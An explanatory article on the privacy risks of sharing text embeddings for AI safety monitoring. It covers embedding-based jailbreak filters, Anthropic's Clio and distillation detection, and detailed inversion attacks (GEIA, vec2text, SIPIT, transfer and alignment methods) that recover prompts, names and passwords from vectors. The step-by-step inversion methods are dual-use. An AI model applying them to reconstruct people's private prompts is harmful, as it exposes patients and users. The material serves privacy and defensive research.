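# Do Shared Text Embeddings Reveal the Prompts Behind Them? Privacy Risks and Protections in AI Safety Monitoring

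## What an embedding is, and what a safety monitor would share

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that a computer model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search tools use embeddings to find documents that answer a question without sharing its wording. AI companies can use them to look for misuse, because prompts (the text people type into a model) with similar embeddings are probably requests for much the same thing.

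Safety monitors, the automated systems and staff that watch for dangerous use of a model, need to compare prompts because a single request often looks harmless. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards, spreads the work over several accounts or passes a threat off as routine research. Another company may hold the rest of the evidence. But prompts can contain diagnoses, client names and unreleased product plans, and privacy rules or contracts often prevent companies from sharing them. A company could instead share a prompt's embedding without sharing its text.

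A person who looks at an embedding sees only decimals, but researchers have been using computers to recover words from embeddings since at least 2020. A company that plans to share embeddings needs to know how much of the prompt someone could recover from them.

### From text to numbers

The model that does the computing is an encoder. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, write the encoder as a function

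φ: Vⁿ → ℝᵈ

where V is the vocabulary, n the number of tokens in the text and d the count of numbers that come out. The text can be long or short; d stays the same. BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder that anyone can download, turns a five-word question and a two-page letter alike into 1,024 numbers.

Pooling makes this possible. Inside the encoder, every token has its own vector, which already reflects the tokens around it, and pooling combines these vectors into one, often by averaging them. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 2), (3, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 1). Their average is (2, 1, 1). Nobody can recover the three vectors from that average with certainty, because countless other triples have the same average. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) say in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* that pooling in real encoders likewise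 means the mapping back to text is not one-to-one, which makes recovery harder.

It is not obvious how much harder pooling makes it to recover a prompt, but a rough calculation suggests that pooling alone is not enough protection. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, so a prompt of 32 tokens carries at most about 500. A vector of 1,024 numbers, at 32 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits, many times more than it needs to record the prompt exactly. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given encoder uses the space that way, since its makers trained it to capture meaning and had no particular reason to preserve wording.

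A toy encoder with three dimensions shows how the comparison works. Let the dimensions stand, loosely, for getting past locks, for household matters and for verse. (The dimensions of a real encoder have no such plain names.)

| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| How do I pick a lock? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Ways to open a door without its key | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Write a poem about my front door | (0, 0.28, 0.96) |

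The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top half is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The bottom half divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. All three toy vectors have length 1, so only the dot product is needed. The two prompts about locks score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, although "a" is the only word they share. The key prompt and the poem prompt score only 0.22, even though both mention a door. With real encoders, even unrelated texts often score well above 0, so deciding whether two texts are similar requires choosing a threshold and testing it.

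### What monitors do with the vectors

The simplest use of embeddings is a blacklist that can catch reworded attacks. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a monitor embeds known attack prompts with one encoder and stores the vectors with labels. It then embeds each incoming prompt with the same encoder and flags any whose similarity to a stored attack passes the threshold. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), a match instead leads to a closer comparison with the five most similar known attacks, and a prompt that matches nothing goes to a separate classifier.

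How much such a list catches depends heavily on how formulaic the attacks are. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) compared prompts in four languages with 13,811 English jailbreaks, prompts built to get a model past its own safety training. They set the threshold so the filter would wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. On one collection of templated attacks, it caught 91.9% of the English versions and at least 78.5% after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. On the most varied collection, it caught between 3.3% and 6.4%. Adding more known attacks to the list caught more jailbreaks but also caused more false alarms.

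False alarms matter for privacy as much as for accuracy. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless prompts, a pipeline that shares everything flagged will share 10,000 prompts from people who did nothing wrong.

Monitors can also group prompts without knowing in advance what to look for. The best-documented case is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built at Anthropic to study how people use its Claude models. A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. An encoder embeds each summary, and a standard procedure called k-means sorts the resulting vectors into k groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Another model then gives each group a title and a description.

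For general research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model audits what remains. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes an auditor that grades each description from 1 (names and other direct identifiers) to 5 (general details only). Safety runs skip both precautions because their purpose is to let a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one safety run, Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Investigators found a network of automated accounts behind them and removed it. In another case, many accounts had used one identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of these schemes varied their format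 enough to evade simple text matching.

Clio also showed that Anthropic's other safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because such documents are full of personal details. A harmless prompt that a monitor flags by mistake may therefore be more revealing than the average prompt.

Clio embeds the summary, never the raw prompt, so a thief who decoded a Clio vector perfectly would recover only the summary. The drawback is that the summary leaves out detail and includes any errors or fabrications the summarising model introduced.

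The third use is linking requests that belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built tools to find such coordination but doesn't say whether they use embeddings. Similarity between prompts is an obvious signal to use, but Anthropic's evidence also included shared payment methods, timing and network addresses.

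### Vectors that stay, and vectors that travel

As long as the vectors stay inside the company that already holds the prompts, they add little to what an intruder could learn, because the intruder could go for the text. The exception is a company that deletes the text and keeps the vectors. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store prompts or responses after it has processed a request. Anthropic left organisations with such agreements out of Clio. If a provider kept embeddings of their prompts for monitoring, those embeddings would be the only surviving record of what they had asked, and the promise would be worth as much as the vectors are hard to decode. (OpenAI's own answer, amid a dispute with Anthropic over data retention that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covered in August and Forlini (2026), in *While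 OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, in October, is a system that gives its staff a narrow warning signal and no content.)

When one organization shares embeddings with another, the recipient holds vectors of text it never had. One reason to share them is that a user banned by one AI company can move to another company's model, or use several at once to avoid detection, as de Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*. That paper calls for a central reporting system to warn other developers, and Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center". Anthropic says it already gives "technical indicators" of distillation campaigns to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Neither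 account describes the shared material as embeddings.

The boundary can also lie between two products of the same company. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) describe a company like their employer, Microsoft, where regulations prevent an enterprise assistant and a consumer chatbot from exchanging prompts. They consider plain embeddings unsafe to share and propose a reduced fingerprint instead.

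| Use | Where the vectors go | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping summaries of conversations (Clio) | They stay inside Anthropic | In use by 2024 |
| Finding coordinated accounts | Anthropic has not said whether it uses vectors | In use by 2026 |
| Matching prompts to a list of known attacks | They stay with the service that runs the filter | Research, tested on public datasets |
| Sending fingerprints between one company's services | Across an internal legal boundary | Research proposal |
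| Sending plain embeddings to another AI company or a central body | Across a company boundary | Hypothetical |

Organizations also share vectors for reasons unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues point out that many firms store embeddings with outside database services, which encourage customers to upload private data by arguing that they share only vectors, not text. A monitoring team that uses such a service has already shared its vectors, even if it has no partner and isn't looking for one.

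### What the recipient holds

Research papers usually label attackers by their access to the encoder, but the labels' definitions vary. In Tragoudaras and colleagues' scheme, a white-box attacker knows everything about the encoder, including its internal parameters; a gray-box attacker knows part of it; and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" both for attackers who can send the encoder any text and for the attacker in their own study, who can send it none. It is therefore more useful for a pipeline's designer to list what a recipient actually has.

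At minimum, a recipient has the vectors. Even with nothing else, it can compare them to see which requests are similar and count how often a request recurs, without recovering any text.

Knowing the encoder's name may greatly change what the recipient can do. If the encoder is free to download, the recipient can run it on any text, as often as it likes, without anyone noticing. If the encoder is behind a paid service, the recipient can still query it, but the service charges for each request and could limit or log requests.

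An attacker who can query the target encoder can produce known pairs, which are texts together with their embeddings from that encoder. The attacker that Tragoudaras and colleagues describe embeds sentences from an unrelated dataset and trains a model on the results to turn embeddings back into text. Such a model is called an inverter, and the reconstruction is called inversion. An attacker can also get pairs without any queries. Huang and colleagues assume a breach that exposes a few documents along with their embeddings, and give their attacker 8,000 pairs in the main experiments and as few as 500 in a harder one. A recipient who is also a customer of the monitored service could make its own pairs by sending unusual prompts and watching for their embeddings among those it receives.

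The last item is metadata, meaning the account, the time, the region and the tools that the model used. Metadata does little to help decode a vector, but it links the result to someone. Gill and colleagues would attach to each fingerprint the region and the tools used, both of which they class as non-private. More detailed records can reveal far more. In one of the distillation campaigns, Anthropic traced accounts to individual researchers by examining request metadata.

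A lawful partner often starts from a better position on this list than a thief does. A thief may get only the vectors, but a partner that wants to search its own traffic for matches must embed that traffic with the same encoder, or the similarity scores will be meaningless. So if companies exchange plain embeddings and do their own matching, every member has the encoder and can use it to produce unlimited pairs of known text and its embedding. A central body that only compares the vectors it receives would not need the encoder. But if the encoder is public, withholding it from that body gives no protection unless the encoder's identity is also kept secret.

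### What can leak

Suppose a clinic's assistant types, "Draft a letter telling Maria Lopez that her biopsy was positive." The recipient gets the vector and could learn any of several things from it.

- The exact text, word for word.
- The meaning, without the wording: someone is writing to a patient with bad test results.
- One name or secret, such as "Maria Lopez", and nothing reliable about the rest. In other prompts the secret might be a password or the code name of a product.
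- An attribute, which is a fact about the text or its author, for instance that the sender works in health care. Attribute inference predicts such a fact straight from the vector and does not rebuild any text.
- The presence of a known text. The recipient guesses the whole prompt, embeds the guess and checks whether it matches the vector. This is a candidate test.

Researchers also study membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a text was in the encoder's training data. Tragoudaras and colleagues looked for traces of such data. Membership inference is a separate danger that concerns people whose writing was used to train the encoder years earlier and who may never have used the monitored service.

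The candidate test is especially important in monitoring because the monitor performs the same operation. The monitor embeds a known attack and looks for vectors close to it. A recipient who can run the encoder can do the same with "How do I leave my husband without him finding out?" Any plain vector that is good enough for the monitor's search is also good enough for the recipient's. Where the wording is predictable and only a name is missing, the recipient can also try a list of names and see which fits best. How reliably this identifies the right name depends on how much changing the name moves the vector.

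### Scoring a reconstruction

Studies of inversion measure success in half a dozen ways, and the same attack can look harmless or very damaging depending on the measure. For example, two attempts to recover the clinic's prompt might produce "Draft a letter telling Anna Schmidt that her biopsy was positive," which has the wrong name, and "Maria Lopez books a table for dinner," which has the right one.

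| Measure | What it counts | Wrong name | Right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the texts are identical under a stated rule; over many prompts, the share that are | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | Shared words in any order, balancing the share of the attempt that is right against the share of the original it covers | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of one, two, three and four words, with a penalty for attempts that are too short | 0.59 | 0 |
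| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | Words paired by similarity of meaning in context, using a language model's internal vectors | High | Low |
| Cosine similarity | Closeness of the embeddings of the two whole texts | High | Low |

The original and the wrong-name attempt each have eleven words, nine of which match. Precision (the share of the attempt that is right) and recall (the share of the original that it covers) are both 9/11, so token F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.82. ROUGE-L is also 0.82 because the nine words are in the same order. BLEU is stricter because it also compares runs of two, three and four words, and the two wrong words break up many of these. Only 7 of 10 pairs, 5 of 9 triples and 3 of 8 runs of four match. The geometric mean of these three proportions and the 9/11 for single words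 is 0.59. The right-name attempt shares "Maria", "Lopez" and "a" with the original, but no run of three words, so its basic BLEU score is zero.

BERTScore and cosine similarity have no single right value, since both depend on the model that computes them. Still, a competent encoder will place a letter about a biopsy much closer to another letter about a biopsy than to a dinner reservation. The choice of scoring encoder matters because an attacker who adjusts a reconstruction until its vector fits the target will get a high cosine score from the target encoder, and that score may overstate how well the wording matches. Huang and colleagues scored with Sentence-BERT throughout, whichever encoder they were attacking. Exact-match rates also depend on the matching rule, since one that ignores capitals and punctuation counts more successes than one that does not.

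The wrong-name attempt scores better on every measure in the table that separates the two, but the right-name attempt may do more harm to Maria Lopez. The wrong-name attempt reveals that some patient had a positive biopsy but points to somebody else, while the right-name attempt gives her name to a stranger. If the vector arrives with the clinic's account attached, her name alone shows that she is probably a patient there. If the date is attached too, the wrong-name attempt could be enough for a colleague or relative to work out whom the letter concerned. None of the six measures accounts for what the recipient already knows, and only exact match guarantees that the name is right. A study concerned with names or passwords has to count them separately.

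A mean token F1 of 0.5 over a hundred prompts can come from a hundred reconstructions that are each half right, or from fifty perfect ones and fifty worthless ones. In the second case, fifty people's prompts have been fully exposed, so a pipeline's designers should ask for the spread of scores and the worst cases before they accept the mean.

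## Rebuilding text with a model trained on the encoder

The most direct way to recover a prompt from its embedding is to train a model on many pairs of texts and their embeddings from the same encoder. The attacker needs to be able to run the encoder but doesn't need its internal parameters. Any partner that does its own matching can already run it.

Early inverters produced only lists of words. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) tested two such methods from Song and Raghunathan (2020) and found that they mostly returned filler such as "the" and "to". A list also loses word order, so "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" produce the same list.

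### GEIA: writing the sentence in one pass

Li and colleagues' own method, the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), trains a decoder, which is a language model that writes text one token at a time. A decoder normally predicts each token from the ones before it. In GEIA it also receives the embedding, placed in front of the first token as though it were a token itself. If the embedding has the wrong number of dimensions for the decoder, one extra layer converts it. The encoder stays fixed, and training adjusts the decoder to reduce this loss:

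L(x) = − Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here f(x) is the embedding of the text x, and w₀, w₁ and so on are the tokens of x. At each position, the decoder assigns a probability to the true next token. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. Training therefore pushes the decoder to use anything in the embedding that makes the true text easier to predict.

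Names are hard to recover this way. In "Draft a letter telling Maria Lopez that her biopsy was positive," grammar and topic make "that" and "was" fairly easy to predict, but only the embedding can supply "Lopez". If the decoder gets too little information about the name from the embedding, it will still write a fluent sentence, but with a more probable name.

Li and colleagues attacked five encoders, using short chat messages and sentences from Wikipedia. Token F1 was between 53% and 63% on the chat messages and between 34% and 37% on Wikipedia. GEIA recovered about 40% of the named entities (such as people, places and organisations) in the chat messages but only about 15% of those in the Wikipedia sentences. The word-list methods recovered less than 3% of either. In ten attempts to reconstruct a question about the population of Fresno, GEIA missed the city's name seven times, and most of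 its reconstructions referred only to "the city". The chat data contains 1,425 different named entities and the Wikipedia data 46,567, so a decoder trained on similar chat has already been trained on most of the names it needs. This probably explains part of the gap between the two datasets.

Tragoudaras and colleagues repeated these experiments, and GEIA's scores for recovered words were within about 1–2% of the originals. GEIA again recovered far more names from chat (26% to 51%, depending on the encoder) than from Wikipedia (12% to 17%).

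GEIA generates a sentence once and does not revise it. But an attacker who made the training pairs by running the encoder could also run it on the reconstructed sentence and measure how far the resulting vector is from the stolen one.

### vec2text: guess, check and correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built their attack, vec2text, around that check. They described inversion as a search for the text whose embedding best fits the target:

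x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the target vector and φ is the encoder. Nobody can try every text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁰ texts of 32 tokens. Vec2text instead uses two trained models to reconstruct the text well after a few dozen rounds.

1. **Collect known pairs.** The attacker embeds millions of texts. For one encoder, Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. They put the cost of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens through OpenAI's paid service at $35, at 2023 prices.
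2. **Train a first-guess model.** This model learns to write a text from its vector alone, much as GEIA does.
3. **Re-embed the guess.** The attacker runs the guess through the encoder, which gives a second vector, ê.
4. **Correct the guess.** Another model, the corrector, receives the target vector e, the guess's vector ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess. It writes a new text.
5. **Repeat.** The attacker embeds the new text and sends it through the corrector again.

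The attacker runs the first-guess model over the training texts, embeds its guesses and trains the corrector to turn each guess into the true text. Training covers only one correction per text, but in use the corrector can improve the same text many times. The corrector is an ordinary language model that takes a sequence of tokens as input, so small additional networks expand each of the three vectors into 16 token-sized pieces. With a 32-token guess, the corrector's input is 48 vector pieces and 32 tokens of text.

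#### Why re-embedding helps

The first-guess model has to turn a vector into text in one step, even though no single number in a real embedding stands for a surname or a date. The attacker then embeds the guess, which shows how the encoder represents a text close to the original. The corrector receives the guess, its vector, and the direction from that vector to the target vector.

With the toy encoder from the previous section, suppose the target is the vector for "How do I pick a lock?", (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the first guess is "Ways to open a door without its key", with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the guess's vector from the target gives (0.2, −0.2, 0). The true text is therefore more about getting past locks than the guess is, less about household matters, and equally unrelated to verse. In a real encoder, if a guess gets only the surname wrong, much of what it gets right cancels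 out of the difference, leaving mainly the effect of the surname.

Morris and colleagues tested how much this feedback contributes by training a second corrector that could edit the text but received no embedding of its guesses. After 50 rounds, the normal corrector recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, and the one without feedback recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess mattered little. Vec2text reached 50.0% exact matches after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% when it started from the first-guess model's output.

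The attacker can also use re-embedding to decide when to stop. Different texts seldom have identical embeddings, so if the cosine similarity between the guess's embedding and the stolen one reaches exactly 1, the attacker can be confident that the guess is the original text. Someone who inverts a thousand stolen vectors can therefore separate the perfect reconstructions from the doubtful ones without seeing the original prompts.

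#### An example in three rounds

The guesses and scores in the following example are invented. The target is the embedding of the clinic's prompt, "Draft a letter telling Maria Lopez that her biopsy was positive."

| Step | Text | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | Write a letter to a patient named Maria about her test results. | 0.86 |
| Round 1 | Draft a letter telling Maria Gomez that her test was positive. | 0.95 |
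| Round 2 | Draft a letter telling Maria Lopez that her biopsy is positive. | 0.99 |
| Round 3 | Draft a letter telling Maria Lopez that her biopsy was positive. | 1.00 |

The first guess describes the situation correctly but omits the surname, the biopsy and the result. Round 1 adds the result and a wrong surname. The new guess's vector is close to the target, and the remaining difference comes mainly from "Lopez" and "biopsy", which round 2 corrects. Round 3 changes only a verb.

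In a real example from Morris and colleagues' paper, the model rebuilt a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass in much the same way. Its first guess had his name right but his birthday, birth year and home town wrong, and scored a similarity of 0.85. The second scored 0.99 even though the day and the town were still wrong, so a similarity that high doesn't prove that a date or place is correct. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

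### What vec2text recovered in 2023

Morris and colleagues attacked GTR-base, a freely available encoder built for search, and text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI sold as a service. The table gives their results on texts of about 32 tokens, roughly two dozen English words. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, so the 0.59 in the previous section's example would be 59.

| Stage | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: exact match | OpenAI encoder: BLEU | OpenAI encoder: exact match |
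|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 0% | 26.2 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% | 44.1 | 5.2% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% | 61.9 | 15.0% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% | 62.3 | 14.8% |
| 50 corrections, several guesses at once | 97.3 | 92.0% | 83.4 | 60.9% |

The 92% in the last row made vec2text well known. Going from 20 corrections to 50 added almost nothing. The large final gain came from beam search, in which the attacker keeps several guesses instead of one. The attacker generates several corrections for each guess, embeds them all, and keeps only those closest to the target for the next round. A search that follows a single guess can get stuck on a version that is nearly right, and keeping alternatives helps avoid this.

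Beam search needs more queries to the encoder, but these are cheap. Morris and colleagues kept at most eight guesses at a time, so each round produces at most 64 candidates, and 50 rounds produce at most 3,200. At 32 tokens per candidate and the 2023 price, embedding them all would cost about one cent per stolen vector.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, and Morris and colleagues had cut them to a length that the inverter was trained on. The inverter recovered longer texts word for word much less often. The 92% figure comes from one attack on one encoder in 2023 and doesn't predict how often an attacker could recover a monitor's prompts.

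A second experiment came closer to the privacy problem by using clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records whose publishers had removed the patients' names. Other researchers had filled the gaps with fake names, and Morris and colleagues kept notes with at least one name and cut them to 32 tokens. Vec2text reproduced 26.0% of these notes exactly, but it recovered 94.2% of first names, 95.3% of last names and 89.2% of full names. The first guess had recovered 10.8% of full names, so most were recovered during correction.

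The exact-match rate would badly understate the privacy risk here. About three quarters of the reconstructed notes contained some mistake, but most of those still included the patient's full name. Some names were slightly wrong, as when "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson", which might still be enough for someone who knows the family to identify the patient. Vec2text did worst on specific medical terms and detailed descriptions, such as "hypoxic" or the time a ventilator was switched off.

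GEIA's difficulty recovering names therefore doesn't show that embeddings leave names out. The two attacks were tested on different encoders and texts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But vec2text's first guess also missed most full names, and the information it later used to correct them must have come from the vector and the encoder.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran vec2text with the models its creators had released. They reproduced the main results, with minor discrepancies that they attributed to missing models and unpublished test splits. They also tested vec2text on leaked passwords, such as "lamborghin1". It recovered a fraction of them exactly, even though passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture and look nothing like the sentences the inverter was trained on. The embedding of a prompt may therefore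 retain a password or access key that someone pasted into it.

### What has changed since 2023

Attackers have adapted vec2text to newer encoders with little redesign. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) kept its architecture and retrained it for commercial encoders from OpenAI and Mistral, which took about 61 hours per encoder on five graphics cards. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) adds a noise-removal stage before the first-guess model and trains on up to 7 million texts.

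Vec2text has to query the encoder throughout the attack, so the encoder's owner could try to stop it by limiting or logging queries. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an inverter that needs the encoder to make its training pairs but can then invert a stolen vector without querying it. The inverter's code and public demonstration come from the search company Jina AI.

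A masked-diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, fills in all positions at the same time, then refines the whole row over several passes (eight in Xiao's model). GEIA and vec2text instead produce tokens from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it. In Xiao's model, the target vector enters every layer by changing how that layer scales and shifts its internal numbers, a technique called adaptive layer normalisation. Because this is the only way the vector enters the model, the same design works for any encoder, although each encoder needs its own training run.

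The inverter has 78 million parameters, compared with about 235 million for each vec2text model. Xiao used 2 million texts from C4 and its multilingual counterpart mC4, two large collections of web pages, to train versions of it for three encoders: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, EmbeddingGemma-300m and Jina's own jina-embeddings-v3. Token accuracy on 32-token texts was 81.3% with the Qwen encoder and between 75% and 79% with the other two.

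Those percentages can't be compared directly with vec2text's 92%, because token accuracy is a more lenient measure than exact match. A text with 6 of its 32 tokens wrong still scores about 81%. Xiao also reports a cosine similarity of 0.87, whereas vec2text's first guesses reached 0.91 on GTR-base and its corrected texts 0.99. The masked-diffusion inverter can revise its own words from one pass to the next, but it never receives the vector those words would produce. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, withholding that information from the corrector cut exact matches from 52.0% to 4.2%. An attacker who gives up queries to avoid detection seems to lose accuracy, although the encoders, languages and texts differ too much to measure the loss.

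Both designs still depend on known pairs of texts and embeddings from the target encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every reconstruction attack it surveys needs either access to the encoder or leaked texts with their embeddings.

### When a monitor reads hidden states

Some safety monitors read a language model's hidden states to judge what the model is dealing with. Hidden states are the vectors that each layer computes for every token as the model processes a prompt. Sharing them exposes much more than sharing one pooled embedding.

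Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, in which each token's state depends on that token and the ones before it. Write r(s) for the final layer's state at the last token of a prompt s. Then, with probability one over the model's random starting parameters,

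s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is called injective. To prove it, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between any two prompts' states as a function of the model's parameters. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance isn't zero. Random starting parameters have zero probability of falling in that set, and the proof shows that standard training never moves them into it. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in existing models and found no two with the same state.

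Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt by working through the hidden states in order. In the clinic's prompt, the state at the first position depends only on "Draft", so the attacker feeds the model one token after another until the state matches. The second state depends only on "Draft a", and the attacker already has "Draft", so again only one token is unknown. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 20 × 50,000, or one million, trials. In practice it takes far fewer, because the algorithm uses the model's gradients (which show how the state would change with the input) to try likely tokens first.

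Nikolaou and colleagues ran SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens with GPT-2 Small, an old language model. It recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the algorithm wasn't relying on the patterns of ordinary language. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts tested on compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

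Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reran SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered every one exactly. Their own slower method recovered 97.5% of a set of 200. In an earlier setting, its errors were mostly on words such as "the" and "of", which have many close neighbours in the model's vocabulary. It recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably, so a reader could fill in most of the words it got wrong.

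Both attacks require the model's parameters, so someone who steals only hidden states from a company's private model can't run them, but anyone can run them on an openly available model. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that final-layer hidden states deserve the same protection as the original text.

### Why one pooled vector is harder

SIPIT works because it can check one token at a time. A pooled embedding prevents this by mixing the whole text into one vector, so the attacker can't test "Draft" without the rest of the sentence. An exhaustive search would have to cover complete texts, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, compared with SIPIT's one million trials. The attacker also has less data. For 20 tokens, a single layer of GPT-2 Small produces 15,360 numbers (768 per token), and averaging over the tokens would reduce them to 768.

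The theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It concerns the state at the last token of a decoder-only model. Many encoders let every token draw on the tokens before and after it, and Słowikowski and Majewski note that the proof doesn't cover such models. Some newer encoders are decoder-only, and the theorem may apply to those whose embedding is simply the last token's state. Even then, it guarantees only that the vector belongs to a single prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from this one vector is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient algorithm to future work.

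Pooling can preserve enough information to identify a text. Arbitrary sets of token vectors can share an average, as the three-token example in the previous section showed, but real prompts are far more restricted. They consist of tokens from a fixed list, and the encoder turns each sequence into one particular set of vectors, so two real prompts need not share an average. Morris and colleagues looked for signs that different texts with the same average were hindering vec2text and found none. For short texts, the pooled vector often contained enough information to identify the exact wording, and the attacker's difficulty was finding that wording.

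## Rebuilding text with little or no access to the encoder

An attacker who trains vec2text needs millions of embeddings from the target encoder. A company might therefore try to protect shared embeddings by keeping the encoder's name secret, limiting queries to it, or making sure that no text leaks together with its embedding. Researchers have built attacks for each of these cases. The attacks usually recover less of the wording than vec2text does, but what they recover often shows what the text was about.

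### A few leaked pairs and no queries

Suppose outsiders can't query a company's private encoder, but a breach exposes some texts paired with their embeddings. Huang and colleagues' transfer attack uses such pairs to build a surrogate, a stand-in for the private encoder.

The surrogate is a freely available encoder with an extra layer, the adapter. Training adjusts only the adapter and has three aims: the surrogate's embedding of a leaked text should be close to the leaked embedding, any two leaked texts should be about as similar under the surrogate as under the private encoder, and a classifier should be unable to tell the two encoders' embeddings apart. The attacker can run the surrogate on any amount of public text, so it can train a GEIA-style decoder on far more data than the leaked pairs provide.

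With 8,000 leaked pairs, the attack reached ROUGE-L scores of 10 to 22 (out of 100) on Wikipedia sentences, film reviews and news, compared with 5 to 15 for a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone. The attacker didn't need to know which encoder it was attacking, since the choice of surrogate changed the similarity score by less than two percentage points.

The attack did much better on clinical notes. Huang and colleagues took the first sentence of each note in MIMIC-III and gave the attacker 4,000 pairs. The attack recovered 98.84% of ages, 99.47% of sexes and about 79% of diseases and symptoms. The decoder trained on leaked pairs alone already recovered 94.73% of sexes but only 7.79% of ages, so the surrogate helped far more with age than with sex.

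Clinical notes suit this attack because many open the same way, with an age, a sex and "with a history of". The recovery rates may be too high, however, because some test notes may have duplicated leaked ones. The reconstructions printed in the paper differ from the originals by only one or two synonyms, such as "different mental status" for "altered mental status". A decoder would produce much the same output if it had memorised the slightly reworded copies of leaked texts that Huang and colleagues added to their training data.

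*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) replaces the surrogate with a single calculation. The attacker first trains a decoder that turns embeddings from the attacker's own encoder into text. Training requires only public text, and took three hours on one graphics card with 150,000 samples. The same decoder works against any target. The attacker must then translate the target encoder's vectors into the ones the attacker's own encoder would have produced.

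A toy case with two dimensions shows how known pairs make this possible.

| Text | Target encoder | Attacker's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Known text A | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Known text B | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unknown text | (−0.6, 0.8) | ? |

The target encoder's vectors are the attacker's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. The two known pairs determine a single matrix W, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), that converts any vector from the target encoder into the attacker's equivalent. Multiplying the stolen vector by W gives −0.6 × (0, −1) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.6), which the attacker's decoder can turn into text.

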